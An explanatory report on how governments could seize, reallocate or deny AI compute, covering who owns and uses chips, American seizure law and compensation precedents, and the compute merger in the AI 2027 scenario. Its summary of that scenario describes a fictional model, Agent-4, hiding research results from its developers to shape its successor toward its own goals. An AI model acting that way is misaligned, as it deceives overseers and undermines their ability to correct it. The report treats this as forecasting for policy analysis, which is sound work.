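# Government seizure and reallocation of AI compute in a crisis, and its effect on the AI race

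## What AI compute is, who controls it and how a state could take it

AI compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. It consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the networks that link them and the electricity they run on. Governments have taken over factories, ships and raw materials in past wars, and might do something similar with compute in a crisis. A government could take the machines for its own use, move them from one domestic company to another, or stop a rival country from using them. There is no public record of any government seizing the compute of a frontier lab, meaning a company or division that develops the most capable AI models. The evidence therefore comes mostly from related cases involving steel mills, patents, chip factories and export rules.

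### Chips and what labs do with them

AI chips do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and labs link thousands of them to work on one problem. The chips are useless without a data centre, and a working one draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI. A government that moved seized chips would need another building with that much spare power to run them.

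Labs use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training fits a model to data, often in one long run across many linked chips. Experiments are mostly smaller runs that test ideas before researchers commit to a big one. Inference means running a finished model to answer users. Much of the hardware can do all three, so they compete for time on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

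A lab that lost a third of its chips would have to choose what to cut. It could cut inference and lose the revenue that pays for its remaining chips, or cut experiments and slow its next model, which customers might not notice for months. That choice would strongly affect how far the seizure set the lab back.

It would also depend on whether the lab could find replacements, and the market is tight. American AI companies cannot get enough chips, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026). *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla 2026) found that demand for model output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Hourly rents for chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A rich lab could still outbid weaker customers, but it would pay more and probably have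 to wait.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ a great deal in power, so a plain count of them says little. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI calculates the figure like this:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" is a compact number format that labs now use widely for both training and inference. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot work in 8-bit formats, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

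H100e is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ, especially for inference, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips pass data to one another. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference, where a model works through long tasks with tools, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. A government that compared an old fleet of chips with a new one by H100e alone would undervalue the new one for serving users.

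### Four parties to one chip

A chip's owner often rents it to a separate lab. The chip may be in one country while the company that supplied it is subject to the laws of another. The owner, the lab, the location and the supplier each give some government power over the chip, but the kind of power differs.

Cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out their capacity, own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A government that seized OpenAI's own property would therefore get its models and contracts but hardly any chips. To get the chips, it would have to go to the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that outside investors co-own some data centres through joint ventures, and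 that others serve as collateral for loans. A government that seized these data centres would have several parties to compensate.

Location is separate from ownership. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain, first by where firms have their headquarters and then by where the activity takes place. Switzerland holds nine positions by headquarters but only one by location, while Vietnam holds one by headquarters and four by location. The report concludes that neither connection establishes government control by itself. That seems right for compute, because a host state can send police to a data centre but cannot compel a foreign parent company to keep supplying software, spare parts and staff.

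The supplier's home country can control chips farthest beyond its own borders. Since 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted China's access to advanced chips made with American inputs and technology (Kondi, 2026). Such a rule can apply even to a sale between two foreign companies abroad. But it works best before the chips are delivered, and *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips have probably reached Chinese users anyway.

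Suppose a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that a Singaporean firm owns. Malaysia can seize the building, Singapore can pressure the owner, and the United States can forbid further chip supplies and perhaps the rental itself. China can give orders only to the tenant, which is doing the AI work. Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee, is at the other extreme. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic as its user. The site, owner, chip supplier and user all fall under American jurisdiction, so control is split only between the two companies.

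### Who has the compute

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s worldwide. Not all of these chips were running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation if chips take one quarter to go into service, and about 12 million if they take two.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone owned about a quarter. Analysts call the five hyperscalers, meaning the largest cloud companies, though Meta has no cloud division. All five are American, so Washington could in principle reach most of the world's compute through five companies, but some of their data centres are abroad, where the host government also has some authority.

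The labs' use of compute looks quite different from its ownership. In September 2026 Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025:

| Lab | Compute used, median estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
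| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The intervals for the top two labs overlap so much that either could have led. The five labs' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of operating compute assuming the shorter installation lag and 51% assuming the longer one. The 38% figure fits Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, which put OpenAI at 10 to 15% of operating compute and the five labs together at probably less than half. Given the 51% figure, "less than half" is likely but not certain.

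Smaller developers use some of the remainder, and so do the systems that choose advertisements and posts for Meta's and Google's users. A government that only needed a lot of compute quickly could seize it from this remainder without taking any from a frontier lab.

The United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI import data reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Europe has roughly 5%.

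Published figures for China's share of AI compute vary mostly because their methods differ. 何 notes that China has about 18% by number of chips, a measure that gives a higher share because Chinese buyers rely on weaker ones. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, gives China 11% measured in gigawatts of power but only about 5% in H100e, since Chinese hardware needs more electricity for the same work. The 5% comes from ownership data that leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of the country's compute. That implies a Chinese total of around 2 million H100e, a tenth of the 20 million sold. The 10% figure is probably better for comparing the strength of countries.

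All of these numbers go out of date quickly. New capacity is doubling every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The ranking of the labs may have changed too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

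### The moves open to a government

A *priority order* is a government order that a supplier must fill before its other customers' orders. The state pays for the capacity it gains, and the other customers wait. This power could redirect a great deal of compute because new supply is so large relative to the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that in one quarter of 2026 the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips totaling 2 million H100e. A priority order for that quarter's output would have yielded more compute than OpenAI's fleet had at the end of 2025, though the chips would still have needed buildings and power.

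*Allocation* is a government decision on who receives a material, service or facility, and on what conditions. A government could tell a cloud company to give one lab's capacity to another lab, or to reserve part of it for hospitals. The total amount of compute stays the same, and the state need not gain any. The US Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, allows both priority orders and allocation.

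*Requisition* goes further: the state compulsorily takes the use or ownership of property, normally with compensation. It gains capacity that already exists, and the previous user loses it at once. Taking only the use would often be enough. For example, a government could replace a lab as a cloud company's customer for a year, while the company kept possession of the chips and its engineers continued to run them.

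*Vesting* transfers ownership of foreign property to the government, while freezing only stops the owner from selling or using it. The main American law for freezing foreign property in an emergency is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. When a state vests a data centre, it gains the computing capacity and the foreign owner loses it, whereas a freeze may leave the machines idle. A state can directly vest or freeze only property within its reach, so vesting does little against a rival that keeps its chips at home.

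*Denial* means stopping a rival from using compute without gaining the use of it oneself. Export bans are the familiar form, but a state can also ban renting chips to the rival's companies. The state's own companies may still benefit when chips are scarce. Europe 2031 argues that the supply chain already produces chips at close to its maximum rate, regardless of who buys them. If so, a chip that one country cannot buy goes to the next customer, and denial partly transfers compute from the rival to other buyers.

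*Destruction*, by bombing or sabotage for example, permanently removes capacity without transferring it to anyone. A government can lift an export ban quickly, but replacing a destroyed data centre requires new chips, which are scarce. The largest sites are obvious targets, though they hold a minority of the world's compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 giant sites accounted for around 27% of it in July 2026, in a count that includes sites still under construction.

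A government might also combine several of these powers to bring its companies' compute under one project (consolidation). How much this would speed up the leading project is an open question.

### Rival companies and rival countries

Moving compute between companies in the same country can change which company leads while having little effect on the race between countries. If the American government had moved 300,000 H100e from OpenAI to Anthropic at the end of 2025, the median estimate of OpenAI's compute would have fallen to 1.44 million H100e and Anthropic's would have risen to 1.49 million. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100e, so reallocating one data centre of that size could have reversed the order of the two labs. The American total and its ratio to China's would not have changed.

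Denying chips to a rival has the opposite effect. If the United States had stopped all chip smuggling to China through 2025, China would have had about a third less compute, and the ranking of American labs would have changed little.

National totals can be a poor guide to the race between labs, though. China's roughly 2 million H100e is only slightly more than OpenAI alone used. Chinese companies divide that compute among many developers and uses, so no Chinese lab comes near OpenAI's share. But if Beijing put all of it behind one lab, that lab would have about as much compute as the best-supplied American lab had at the end of 2025, despite the seven-to-one American lead overall.

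Requisition is the hardest to classify, because its effect depends on what the state does with the machines. If an American agency took a lab's compute and trained frontier models on it, the US might maintain or improve its position against China. If the agency used it for logistics or code-breaking, the lab would fall behind both its American and Chinese competitors.

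## The AI 2027 scenario, in which the United States merges its labs' compute

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which an American president closes five companies' AI projects and sells most of their compute to the market leader. Five forecasters published it in April 2025 as their best guess at how AI might come to outperform people at nearly everything. The group publishes as the AI Futures Project, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Millions of people have read the story, including Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, explains most of the numbers on chips.

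AI 2027 is a projection, so it is not evidence of what a government will do. It is useful because its authors put figures on a seizure and considered who would have to agree to it. They call much of the work guesswork and say they were not recommending anything. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

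The story splits into two endings in late 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in *Footnotes*, their notes to the scenario, that the authors wrote the "race" ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They found the "slowdown" ending harder because this time they were trying to reach a good outcome. The merger of compute happens in the slowdown ending, so it is weaker as a forecast than the government's contingency plan for a merger, which comes before the split.

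### China's development zone

The two main companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, are fictional. China centralises first. In mid-2026 it has 3 million H100 equivalents, about 12% of the world's AI compute and twice what it had a year earlier. Huawei chips make up just over half of the increase, and smuggled chips most of the rest. The Chinese leadership orders the country's AI companies to share their research, and over the following year they merge into a collective under DeepCent.

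The collective's machines go to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Beijing fills the zone mostly by sending it new chips, at first about 80% of them. The zone's share of the country's compute rises quickly because the total stock is growing so fast. If half of the country's chips are less than a year old and 80% of those went to the zone, it would hold 40% of the total, which is its share in February 2027. By August it has 60%, or 5 million H100e drawing 4 gigawatts. DeepCent uses another 15% of the country's compute at other sites. The rest runs services such as social network recommendation systems, or sits in small clusters that are hard to protect from American hackers.

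The US government moves more slowly. In late 2026 the Defense Department gives OpenBrain a contract with a high-priority rating. In February 2027 officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain, but the president's advisers from the technology industry argue that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president settles for stricter security requirements.

### The contingency plan of August 2027

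By August, AI systems are doing most of the research at both companies. AI 2027 estimates that OpenBrain's research on algorithms advances 25 times as fast as it would without AI help, and DeepCent's 10 times as fast. It attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to a shortage of compute. China is only two months behind, but at OpenBrain's pace that equals about four years of research without AI help.

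The White House draws up plans in case the American lead shrinks. Under one plan, the government would use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute would rise from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent would have 10%. The Pentagon also prepares to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort.

The 10% figure slightly overstates DeepCent's share because it covers all of China. If DeepCent uses three quarters of that, as Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes imply, the merged American project would have nearly seven times DeepCent's compute rather than five times.

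In the scenario, American companies hold 70% of the world's compute, but the merged project gets only 50%. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the other 20% is in small clusters, runs critical applications or would be too hard to bring up to the required security standard. This allowance is sensible, since a planner who counted every American chip would overstate the project's size by 40%.

### The merger of November 2027

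In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's staff discover that their best model, Agent-4, has been hiding research results from them so that it can shape its successor to its own goals. OpenBrain shuts the model down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 is much less useful, speeding up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. DeepCent makes no such change and catches up.

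The president then negotiates with the heads of the other American companies and invokes the DPA. The order effectively ends the advanced AI projects of the five leading rivals. They sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which brings its share to the 50% envisaged in the August plan. The executives join an oversight committee for the merged project. The companies hold five to ten seats, and government officials, including the president, hold another five to ten.

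### Why the company heads have to agree

Closing a company's main project and transferring its machines to a competitor goes beyond priority orders and allocation, and looks more like requisition. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that forcing companies to do this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In their version, the executives make it possible by cooperating. They bring no lawsuits, accept token payments, and move to OpenBrain with much of their staff.

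The AI 2027 scenario depends on the companies forgoing lawsuits, because the American lead is at most a couple of months and a court could use that up just by suspending the order while it heard arguments.

The payments matter because the hardware is expensive. Dean projects a world stock of 80 to 100 million H100e in late 2027, and a cost of about $15,000 per H100e for that year's chips. At that price, 30 per cent of the stock would cost roughly $360 billion to $450 billion, around three times the $140 billion that Dean expects the leading company to earn in 2027. OpenBrain could perhaps pay in shares, since the story values it at $10 trillion a few months later. But its rivals would also be giving up their place in a race for control of the world's most powerful technology, and could ask for almost anything in return. In the story, their main compensation is seats on the committee.

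A government can seize machines more easily than it can compel staff to work. jhallard's 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* treats tacit knowledge, the know-how people carry in their heads, as a central difficulty in taking over a lab. Engineers who resent a merger can resign, or stay and do little. In the scenario, this matters less by late 2027 because AI systems are doing nearly all the research. A government that tried to merge the labs' compute earlier would depend much more on the engineers.

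AI 2027 says less about the owners of the chips. The people who consent in the scenario are the heads of AI companies, but labs such as Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the president would need the cloud companies' agreement too.

### How the merger buys time for safety

In December 2027 the American and Chinese models are about equally capable, and OpenBrain has five times the compute. Clever human researchers used to make up for a shortage of chips, and "AI 2027" cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. In the scenario they no longer can, because AI does the research on both sides.

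Compute still limits that research because ideas need testing. Even with 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at 50 times human speed, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster than without AI, because the copies have to wait for chips to run experiments. Rivals' chips would let OpenBrain run more of them. Dean expects the leading company to devote 35% of its compute to experiments by the end of 2027 and only 6% to running AI researchers, though Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess.

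OpenBrain can therefore use a safer, weaker model for a while without falling behind. Hundreds of specialists in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, join the project by January 2028. They develop a second version of the model that is more capable and, in the story, trustworthy. By February, its successor speeds up research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model.

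That is a small gap for a fivefold advantage in compute. In August OpenBrain had only twice China's compute, but its multiplier was two and a half times China's. The gap may be small partly because DeepCent has kept its less safe and more capable design. By February, American cyberattacks are also slowing China's progress by 40%. *AI 2027* does not separate the effect of the chips from that of the sabotage, so readers cannot determine how much of the lead came from the merger alone. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* attempts a calculation of that kind for a national project.

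The extra time also runs out quickly. OpenBrain has a superintelligent model by April 2028. Some people ask for more time to check it, but the project goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. The merger has also alarmed China's leaders, who consider going to war if they cannot get a mutual slowdown.

The merger does not force OpenBrain to use its advantage for caution. Kokotajlo and Lifland report from their own conversations that most people at frontier labs do not expect to need to slow down. Dean forecasts that a company that keeps racing would give alignment 3% of the compute it uses for internal work. If a president merged the labs without changing that priority, the race would only get faster.

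### The assumptions against measured shares

The compute figures have held up well so far. The measured figures below come from Epoch AI, except for the lead between labs, which the AI Futures Project estimated itself.

| Quantity | Projection of April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million H100e sold |
| American share | 70% in 2027 | 72% of deliveries since 2022 |
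| Chinese share | 10–12% in 2026–2027 | About 10% |
| Leading lab's share, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 10–15% |
| Leading lab's lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Spending on AI data centres has exceeded the forecast. Dean projected $600 billion worldwide in 2026, but a study by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace put the figure at almost $1 trillion.

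It is less certain that a merger could bring half the world's compute under one company, but the number is reasonable. The five largest American labs already used between 38% and 51% of operating compute at the end of 2025. Dean expects the four labs behind the leader to use a combined 42% to 45% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, so OpenBrain would need about two thirds of their compute to raise its share by 30 percentage points. It would have to manage many sites, though, because the giant data centres hold only a minority of the world's compute. Some American-owned machines are also abroad, where an order under the DPA might not be enough to move them.

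The scenario's account of China is more speculative. China's compute was still split among many developers at the end of 2025, and Dean forecasts that 90% of it will go to advanced AI development by the end of 2027. If Beijing did not centralise this compute, the leading Chinese lab would have far less than 10% of the world's total, and OpenBrain could slow down without taking its rivals' compute.

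The scenario's assumption of a clear American leader has been its least accurate. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found compute growth mostly on pace but the race between the top American companies much closer than predicted. This weakens the case for the merger more than any error in the chip numbers would. In the scenario, the other companies are months behind and have already lost, so a committee seat looks attractive to them. A company that was level with the leader, or expected to overtake it next month, would have a strong reason to challenge the merger in court. The president would also have to choose the winner, because no company would be clearly ahead.

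### Criticism and later revisions

The *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* criticizes this choice, arguing that OpenBrain can only be OpenAI in practice and that politicians such as Vance will read it that way. Dean's forecast gives the objection some support, because it assumes for illustration that OpenAI leads in 2027. On this reading, the slowdown ending shows a good outcome from giving one real company its competitors' machines. A commenter on the critique expects less conflict, reasoning that researchers at American labs already exchange ideas and that OpenBrain would probably take in researchers from the closed projects.

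A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the United States was unlikely to name one firm the winner, especially under the current administration, because companies keep overtaking one another. This is only one reader's opinion, but it fits the later finding of a narrow lead. A merged project might also waste part of its advantage through bad management, since two teams with identical chips can progress at very different speeds.

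The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now recommends nearly the opposite of a merger. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, AI research would become public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier. The project argues that whoever wins the present race will probably not have much of a lead and will not slow down alone for safety's sake. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on a company slowing down alone and on a merger restoring its lead. The project also warns that, even if the technology works as intended, a tiny group or a single person could end up controlling the world's only superintelligent systems. Merging the labs would make that more likely, although the committee in *AI 2027* is an attempt to share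 control.

Their forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. Early in 2026 they judged progress on their quantitative measures to be about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which suggested that AI would take over its own development somewhat later than the scenario had it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026 they estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

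## The steel seizure of 1952 and the limits on taking American companies' property

In *AI 2027*, the president gets the rival companies' compute with their consent. A president without that consent would face a legal precedent from the Korean War. In April 1952, Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills, and 55 days later the Supreme Court made him give them back. The case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, is still the main authority on when a president may take over private industry.

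### How Truman took the mills and lost them

The steel companies and the steelworkers' union disagreed over pay and conditions in late 1951. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which oversaw wartime wage controls, but its report did not lead to a settlement. The union then called a national strike for April 9, 1952. Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defence because nearly all weapons needed steel. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to seize most of the mills and keep them running. The order, which FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* reproduces with the opinions, cited the president's general powers but no particular statute.

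Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. They still handled the companies' money and could pay dividends. A government that seized a data centre would probably make similar arrangements.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. One judge refused to halt the seizure on April 9. Another ordered the government to give up the mills on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, began hearing arguments on May 12 and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on June 2. Truman returned the mills immediately and the workers went on strike.

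That was fast for three levels of court, but the government had the mills for almost the whole time. A lawsuit might therefore not stall a merger like the one in *AI 2027*, because a court could do as the appeals court did in 1952 and let the government keep what it had taken while the case went on. A delay like that would matter more with compute than with steel. The owner of a returned mill can go back to making steel, but a government that had trained models on seized chips for 55 days would still have the models, and the lab would have lost 55 days of research.

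### What the Court decided

Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Black found no act that authorised the seizure. Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in labour disputes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. Black also held that the president's role as commander in chief did not authorise the seizure. Military commanders have broad powers where there is fighting, but he held that taking private property at home to keep production going was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers".

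Justice Robert Jackson joined the majority and wrote a separate opinion, which courts now use as the standard test. He sorted presidential actions into three categories, according to what Congress has done on the subject.

A president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorisation, and anyone who challenges the action has a heavy burden. An order to take over data centres would have that authorisation if Congress had passed a law allowing such takeovers in an emergency, or if the president issued the order under one of the older seizure laws and met its conditions.

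When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. Jackson did not put the steel seizure in this category, because Congress had already laid down procedures for seizing industrial property. Some of those procedures are still law, and they cover industrial plants in general. That weakens an argument government lawyers might make, that a data centre seizure falls in the zone because Congress has never written a seizure law for computing.

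A president has the least power when acting against the expressed or implied will of Congress. A court will uphold such an order only if it finds that Congress has no authority over the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category. An order that took a data centre from one lab and gave it to a competitor would probably fall in the same category, since the laws still in force allow seizure for military supply and set conditions that such an order would not meet.

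Jackson had been attorney general in 1941, when President Roosevelt seized a California aircraft plant during a strike, and Truman's lawyers cited that seizure as a precedent. Jackson replied that the aircraft company was under contract to supply the government and had government-owned machinery on site. Its owners had practically consented, and Congress had authorised the seizure of plants that refused defence orders. By that reasoning, a president would have the strongest legal case for seizing a data centre that already did defence work and whose owner did not object.

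### The laws Truman did not use

One of the three statutes available to Truman was the Taft-Hartley Act, which would have let the government ask a court to block the strike for 80 days. That power is of little use for compute unless data centre workers go on strike.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed the government to requisition equipment and to take real property through a court, a procedure called condemnation. The administration's lawyers called this procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". These requisition and condemnation powers lapsed in 1953. The act still allows priority orders and allocations, but an article in Lawfare notes that its powers of compulsion were designed for steel mills and tank factories and fit AI awkwardly. This is a weak point in *AI 2027*, where the president invokes the act to merge the labs' compute, because the act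 no longer allows the government to requisition machines that companies refuse to sell.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 let the president seize a plant that did not fill a defence order. Truman had placed no such orders before April. After losing in court, the administration began placing them on June 12, and by mid-July newspapers expected a second seizure within a week. The companies and the union settled on July 24. The threat probably helped, though the government had also offered the companies a higher steel price, and the strike had become very costly for everyone.

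### Whether a data centre fits the plant-possession clause

Section 18 is still in force as 50 U.S.C. 3816, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*. A seizure under it takes several steps:

1. The president decides that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials". Congress must have authorised their purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions now belong to other agencies.
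2. The government places an order with a company that has a plant, mine or "other facility" capable of producing them. If the order is worth more than $25 million, the president must first notify the armed services committees of both houses and wait 60 days, during which either house can veto it.
3. The company must give the order whatever precedence the president prescribes and fill it by the president's deadline, or as soon afterwards as possible.
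4. If the company refuses or fails to do so, the president may immediately take possession of any of its facilities and operate them through a government agency.
5. The government pays a fair rental. Anyone who wilfully disobeys the order faces up to three years in prison.

A data centre easily counts as a "facility", but its output is harder to describe as "articles or materials", because a cloud company sells the use of its machines rather than goods. Government lawyers could argue that a trained AI model is an article and that the data centre produces it. That argument might work for a model built to a military order, but it is weak for ordinary computing time. A chip factory fits the clause much better.

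The clause also requires the goods to be for use by the military or the former Atomic Energy Commission. Compute for a military model or nuclear weapons simulations might qualify if the court accepted compute as an "article", but compute for a commercial lab's next general-purpose model would not. The clause is also a poor legal basis for merging the labs, because it requires a government agency to operate the seized plant and so would not cover simply giving the plant to a rival lab.

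The 60-day wait would apply to almost any order large enough to matter. At the $15,000 per H100e that Dean projected for 2027, $25 million buys fewer than 1,700 H100e, while Colossus 1 has about 300,000. Renting would provide more compute for the same money, but not enough to change which lab leads. Congress added the wait in 1973, so Truman never faced it. The wait is longer than the whole *Youngstown* case, and long recesses do not count towards the 60 days. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single house of Congress cannot veto executive action, so the one-house veto is probably void, but a court might still enforce the notice and the wait.

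Other parts of the clause favour the government. Justice Tom Clark pointed out in *Youngstown* that the clause covers a company that "fails" to fill an order, whereas earlier versions covered only one that refused. A cloud company whose machines were already fully in use might therefore lose a data centre even if it had not refused an order. The president may also take "any" of the company's facilities, so failure to fill one order could put all its sites at risk.

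Two other surviving laws are closer to wartime powers. Under 10 U.S.C. 4882, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, the president may seize a plant "in time of war or when war is imminent" if its owner refuses an order for arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". It has no spending threshold or 60-day wait, so it would be the more useful law if a war over Taiwan looked close. But it covers plants that can manufacture such things, and computing is hard to describe as manufacturing. A similar law for the Navy's ships and war material, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Procurement of ships and material during war*, lets the president take part of a factory and leave the rest. That would suit a data centre with several customers if a court accepted that computing was war material.

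Lawyers have also looked at section 606(c) of the Communications Act, an emergency power over communications equipment. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranks it among the less promising ways to regulate AI. A president who wanted to seize a data centre today would have to stretch the meaning of one of these laws or ask Congress for a new one.

### What the government would owe

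Even when a seizure is lawful, the government must pay for it, because the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The closest precedent for taking a working data centre is *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), a Supreme Court case about a laundry in Omaha. The Army took over the family-owned business in November 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes. It kept most of the 180 employees and one of the owners as manager, and returned the plant in March 1946. The company had no other plant, so it could not serve its customers in the meantime.

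A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, plus about $46,000 for damage beyond normal wear. The Supreme Court agreed that market rent was the right measure for the plant. It also held, by five votes to four, that the government must pay for the temporary loss of the customer base if the owners could show that a buyer would have paid for it. The dissenters objected that the Army had never used those customers. The majority answered that compensation depends on what the owner loses, regardless of what the government gains.

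Compensation for a data centre would therefore start from the market rent of the chips and building. A lab that lost customers because it had no other compute could also claim for that loss, though most frontier labs use several suppliers and would find this harder to prove than the laundry did. Compensation for a lost lead over competitors would be harder still to win, because the Court excluded value that comes from an owner's unique needs and required solid evidence for anything intangible. A lab might show that investors had paid for its lead, but a judge could easily find the amount too speculative.

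*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) concerned who bears a business's operating losses while the government controls it. In 1943 the government took over most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike and had the existing managers run them. Pewee's mine lost about $36,000 in just over five months. Four justices reasoned that a government that runs a business must bear its losses, even if the owner would have lost more. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would have charged the government only for losses it had caused. The Court upheld an award of $2,241 for extra wages, and Pewee had not appealed for the rest. If the government took over an AI lab that spends far more than it earns, the difference between the two rules could be billions of dollars. The four justices' rule would make taxpayers cover the whole loss, but it never had a majority.

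It is also uncertain whether a lab would be paid if the government took chips that it rents. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a customer lost a valuable contract to buy steel because the government had requisitioned the steel company's output. The Court held that the government owed the customer nothing, because it had taken the steel and only prevented the contract from being carried out. Tenants have a stronger claim. In 1942 the government took part of a General Motors lease on a building, and the Court allowed the cost of moving out to count towards the rent the government owed. A lab that leases a particular building or set of machines would resemble General Motors. A lab that buys computing time as a service would be more like the steel customer, so the cloud company might be paid while the lab got nothing.

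The government may owe nothing if it closes a business without taking it over. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to shut, and the owners claimed compensation. They lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines. The government might also owe nothing for ordering a company to stop training models, and the cloud company could then rent the chips to someone else.

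Owners can claim compensation for a lawful seizure but cannot refuse the seizure, and paying them does not make an unlawful seizure legal. Truman's lawyers argued that the steel companies did not need a court order blocking the seizure because they could claim money later. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful taking. The cost of compensation may deter a government from permanently taking many data centres, but a year's rent on one is unlikely to deter it in a crisis.

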